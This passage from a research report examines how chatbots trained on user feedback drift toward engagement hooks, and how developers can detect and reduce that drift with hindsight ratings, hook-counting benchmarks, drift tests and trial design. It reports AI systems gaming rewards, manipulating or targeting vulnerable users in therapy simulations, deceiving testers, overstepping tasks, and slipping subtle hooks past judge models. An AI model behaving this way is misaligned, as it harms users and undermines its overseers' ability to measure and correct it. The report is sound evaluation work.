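Paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scores 0.8. With simulated shoppers, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but true value fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true value.

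Two hundred people then tested models trained in each way by shopping for products that met assigned requirements. They rated the chatbot before learning whether their purchase met the requirements, and again afterward.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
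| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The ratings participants gave before learning the outcome were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better model. The gains in the other three measures are large and statistically significant. However, participants chose from preset questions, read prepared answers, and learned the outcome within minutes, whereas many people in real life learn it much later or never.

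This is good evidence that training on hindsight ratings reduces misleading advice, but the evidence that it reduces sycophancy is weaker. On one sycophancy benchmark, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667. Liang and colleagues didn't measure whether either trained model prolonged conversations, and they didn't retrain the models on what participants said.

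Hindsight should still work well against cliffhangers. A simulator could continue the same conversation from a complete answer and from a cliffhanger, and the rater would see that both users got the same five tips but the cliffhanger took an extra turn. Hindsight should work less well for companionship, where the harm or benefit may take months to appear and is hard to simulate. Follow-up ratings from real users also miss the people who left. They can't correct for mistakes that users never discover either, such as the false beliefs in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations.

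### Feeds that don't rank by engagement

A company could also stop using engagement signals and rank replies by something else, such as survey answers. Trials on social media give some idea of how this would affect usage. Chronological feeds reduced engagement on Facebook and Instagram, but on X the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

Chronological order ignores quality as well as engagement, so a better alternative might reduce engagement less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement, which is the most hopeful of these results for a company worried about losing users. It ran for six months, long enough to outlast users' first reaction to a new feed.

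The evidence for survey-based ranking is thinner. The gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter suggests a feed ranked by users' answers would look different, but the study that found this gap didn't measure how much people would use such a feed. No trial covered here ranked a live feed by survey answers and followed its use over time. Surveys also have the same problem of who responds, and they could reward flattery in a chatbot as easily as thumbs-up ratings do.

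### How well each measure is supported

The grades in this table show which problem each piece of evidence concerns. "Theory only" means there is an argument for an effect on engagement-seeking but no direct test of it.

| Mitigation | Mechanism | Best evidence | Known failure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh anchor data | Pulls habits toward a fixed source | Wei and colleagues: image classes stayed nearly even with 90% real data | General safety data barely reduced harm in therapy simulations | Simulation for selected habits; theory only for engagement-seeking |
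| Keeping old data | Makes each round a smaller part of the pool | Gerstgrasser and colleagues: language models avoided collapse | Delays a selected habit without stopping it | Simulation for collapse; theory only for engagement-seeking |
| Weights that ignore later turns | Removes the advantage of long conversations | Mathematics of imitation | Doesn't correct biased user reactions | Theory only |
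| Weights per user or by who joined | Limits the influence of heavy and loyal users | Hashimoto and colleagues: better retention for a smaller group | Equal weights per user ignore people who left | Simulation for unequal service; theory only for engagement-seeking |
| Random exploration | Collects reactions to replies the system would not choose | Jiang and colleagues: slower narrowing of interests | A little noise sped up the narrowing | Simulation for recommenders; theory only for chat |
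| Exposure correction | Stops current habits from inflating their own weight | Chaney and colleagues: less excess similarity | Noisy weights; the underlying preference remains | Simulation for recommenders; theory only for chat |
| Distance limit from a fixed model | Caps the total change | Han and colleagues used one in a live test but didn't isolate its effect | "Bye" still roughly quadrupled | Theory only |
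| Lower weight on user reactions | Leaves more influence to other rewards | Han and colleagues: no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight | "Bye" still almost tripled | Deployed chat system for reward hacking; theory only for engagement-seeking |
| Minimum helpfulness score | Excludes replies that withhold help | Proposed by Han and colleagues | Needless offers can pass | Theory only |
| Retraining the reward model | Removes a bias once both replies in a comparison share it | *Alignment Tampering*: growth suppressed by round five | Slow to act; quality improved more slowly | Simulation for bias; theory only for engagement-seeking |
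| Correcting the reward after drift appears | Removes the advantage of the habit | Cursor: ended the fall in editing caused by needless questions | Needs a measure that reveals the habit | Deployed chat system, for one coding assistant |
| Judge filtering | Removes bad examples | Williams and colleagues: often less harmful behavior | Subtler manipulation replaced lies | Simulation for manipulation, with mixed results; theory only for engagement-seeking |
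| Hindsight ratings | Rewards outcomes instead of first impressions | Liang and colleagues: regret fell from 64% to 23% | Can't correct harm that users never discover | Simulation and a human study for misleading advice; theory only for engagement-seeking |
| Ranking without engagement signals | Removes the direct reward for use | Six-month trial: less polarization without lower engagement | Chronological feeds reduced use on Facebook and Instagram | Recommender for polarization; theory only for chat |

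## Tests and release checks that detect the drift

The developer of an ordinary chatbot has no measure as clear as Cursor's editing rate, but can count the hooks in the chatbot's replies and check whether the count rises from one version to the next. To learn whether any extra conversation benefited users, the developer needs to run a trial with them.

### Benchmarks that count hooks

EUDAIMONIA, the benchmark whose design code forbids engagement hooks, contains 969 opening messages. Huang and colleagues took 322 unchanged from WildChat and used language models to adapt the other 647 from WildChat messages. Each tested model replies once to each message. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks the reply against only those of the nine requirements that models tend to break when answering that message. About 510 of the 3,147 checks are for engagement hooks.

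The judge's instructions list eight kinds of hook, including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, claims to be always available, and invitations to return that aren't tied to a task. A single hook counts as a violation unless the user asked for a chatty companion. The benchmark doesn't test whether any of these hooks prolong conversations. Affectionate sign-offs count too, so the Meta model that learned to say goodbye might score badly for replies that ended conversations. The list doesn't include needless clarifying questions, the habit Cursor's model picked up.

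The table shows how often the four newest models, all from September 2026, failed checks of any kind.

| Model | Opening messages | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |

Grok 4.7 failed the smallest share of its hook checks among the 26 models tested, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model. The older Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36%. These rates don't show how often people encounter hooks in everyday use, because Huang and colleagues picked messages that had already drawn violations from older models. A message gets a hook check only if an older model used a hook in reply to it, so a new version could add hooks elsewhere without affecting its score. A developer looking for drift should check every reply for hooks.

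The longer conversations come from 229 real exchanges of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean. Hooks account for 26% of the checks in these conversations, compared with 16% for opening messages, so a test of first replies alone would miss many hooks. Every model continues from ChatGPT's original replies, which makes versions easy to compare but leaves out any effect of a model's own earlier hooks on the conversation.

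Judge models label hooks less reliably than people do. When pairs of people labeled 20 replies for hooks, they agreed on 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human labels 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, not much better than chance. Of all the benchmark replies checked for hooks, GPT-5.4 flagged 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49%. The choice of judge hardly affects the overall ranking of models, but a company that switched judges between model versions could make its hook rate appear to change by 30 points, or hide a real change of that size.

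Small changes in a prompt's wording also reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since the models' replies vary even when the wording stays the same.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six manipulative patterns. The one called "user retention" covers attempts by a chatbot to foster a sense of friendship, not whether people keep using it. Three judge models found this pattern in an average of 77% of replies across 14 models, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The judges agreed with human annotators on 81% to 88% of these labels. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

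The average is high partly because the prompts were deliberately written as requests for friendship. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks the model to chat for a while and says they could really use a friend. Kran and colleagues would count a reply in which the model acts as a friend as user retention, while EUDAIMONIA's check for hooks would probably not flag it because the user asked for company. Either benchmark could also miss hooks aimed at a small group of users, just as standard tests missed the targeted manipulation in the therapy simulations.

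### Measuring change between versions

If one version fails 36% of its hook checks and the next fails 39%, the difference could be drift or chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test to distinguish the two. It has 30 questions for each tendency it measures, such as accepting human oversight, and each question has six wordings. Each version answers every wording twice, and a classifier labels the answers.

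The two sets of answers from one version should differ only by chance, so comparing them shows how much noise to expect. Kaplan then calculates the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × standard error of the difference between versions

With 30 questions, the test could detect a shift in self-interested behavior of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, because its answers were very stable. With reasoning off, and in Llama 3.1 8B, answers varied more, and the smallest detectable shift was roughly 6 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better classifier.

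Kaplan's test covers self-interest, oversight and harmful requests, not engagement, and Kaplan created the drift deliberately by fine-tuning two small models on bad medical or financial advice. A developer would have to write new questions about hooks but could use the same arithmetic. If a model fails about 36% of EUDAIMONIA's 510 hook checks, the smallest change between versions that the benchmark could reliably detect is around 8 percentage points. Comparing the versions' replies message by message might lower that somewhat.

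A slow drift could go undetected by such a test indefinitely if the developer compares each version only with the one before. In the earlier invented example, where hooks spread from 10% to 66% of replies in thirty rounds, no single round adds more than 2.4 points, below even the 3-point limit. But the total increase over the original version passes 6 points in the sixth round and 12 in the tenth. A developer therefore needs to keep an old version and test every new one against it.

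Kaplan's results suggest three more precautions.

- *Train a matched control.* Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone made Llama refuse 19 points fewer harmful requests, so some change comes from training of any kind. To find out whether deployment conversations cause more hooks, a developer could train a second copy in the same way with other data in their place.

- *Test with reasoning on and off.* After training on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen looked almost unchanged when it reasoned first, with a shift of about 1 point. With reasoning off, the same model had shifted by 30 points. In EUDAIMONIA, extra reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's hook rate only from 36% to 34%, but that was an ordinary released model, not one trained to drift.

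- *Report hooks separately.* In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven tendencies showed no clear change, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in real releases. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer requirements overall than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI rose by 16 points.

A consistent judge doesn't have to be perfect, because errors it makes equally on both versions cancel out. But the errors don't cancel if a new version replaces obvious cliffhangers with hints that the judge misses. A developer should keep the replies from every version so a better judge can rescore them all later.

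### Why an ordinary A/B test can favor the drifting version

If hooks bring people back, an A/B test that counts return visits will favor the version with more hooks. After releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap in its own A/B tests, which it said lacked the right signals to show the sycophancy in enough detail.

Earlier releases may also have driven away people who dislike hooks. A company that tests only on current users would then overestimate how much people like hooks. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because both groups come from the remaining users.

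### A trial that separates usefulness from prolongation

A better trial would change what the company compares, what it measures and when it asks users for feedback. No published chatbot trial appears to combine these changes.

For the first part, the company would keep a small, randomly chosen control group of users on one frozen version of the model for, say, a year, while everyone else received each new release. The difference between the groups would show the combined effect of all the releases, including any that were too small to detect one at a time. The comparison has to include people who quit, because otherwise a version could look better simply because the users who disliked it had left. Both groups should also get the same new features and urgent safety fixes, so that the effect of adding image generation, for example, isn't mistaken for the effect of a change in the model's conversational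 habits.

At the end, the company could move some users from the newest version back to the frozen one. If those users kept having unusually long conversations, the releases had probably changed their habits as well as the model's replies.

The trial would then measure how many people got what they came for and how many turns it took. These figures are invented.

| Version | Users who got what they needed | Average turns | Completed tasks per 100 turns |
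|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 70% | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| More useful | 80% | 4.4 | 18.2 |
| Prolongs conversations | 70% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Ends them too soon | 55% | 3.0 | 18.3 |

The more useful version and the one that prolongs conversations both increase the average number of turns, but only the first helps more people. The company can tell them apart by measuring completed tasks per turn. It also needs to report the completion rate, because the version that gives up too soon would score highest on completed tasks per turn alone. It should compare similar tasks, because people may bring harder problems to a better model.

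Companionship has no task to complete, and people may not notice how their use is changing. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the US who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations. One said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Noticing the change rarely made people stop, so continued use is weak evidence that they were happy with it.

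The company should therefore ask a random sample of users again after a week and after several months, including people who have left. It could ask whether a conversation was worth the time and whether they wish it had ended sooner. Heavy use alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot was helping or harming them. Participants in the study described real support, often when therapy was unaffordable or they didn't want to burden friends. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have been better off using chatbots less.

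The company should report results for heavy and vulnerable users separately, because averages can hide harm to them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a new version raises their rate of regret from 20% to 40%. If regret among everyone else falls from 10% to 9%, the overall rate still falls, from 10.2% to 9.6%. The company should define these groups by what people did before the trial, because a version that increases use would otherwise change who counts as a heavy user.

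Trials also need to recruit extra people from small groups, such as vulnerable users. In a trial with 10,000 people per version, only about 200 on each version would be vulnerable, too few to reliably detect a rise in regret of less than about 11 points. Identifying vulnerable users requires sensitive information, which the company should keep out of training so that the model doesn't learn to target them, as models did in the therapy simulations.

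### What developers have adopted since 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, its research on emotional reliance hadn't been part of the release process. The company said it was adding sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and promised to explain known limitations with each update. Engagement isn't on its list of blocking concerns, though "personality" could cover a model that prolongs conversations.

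In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also reports poor scores on alignment tests, but objects to a private company making such decisions. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a model's conduct, but not that it would do so over more frequent engagement hooks, especially if they also increased use.

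OpenAI already compares model versions on behavior other than engagement-seeking. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of them drawn from real use. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. A developer could run a similar comparison on ordinary chats and count engagement hooks. A clean result would still need caution because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

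No developer appears to publish test results for engagement-seeking behavior across successive model versions. Meta came closest with its AI characters, but it reported how much each version increased engagement, which was the goal, and not whether the added use served people. A score for emotional reliance would capture only some engagement-seeking behavior, because a chatbot can prolong a conversation without making anyone attached to it, for example by putting a cliffhanger in a recipe.

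Huang and colleagues produced the closest thing to a public record by testing several generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for hooks. They could see only what the models wrote. The companies are much better placed to measure whether people then stayed longer and whether they were glad they did.
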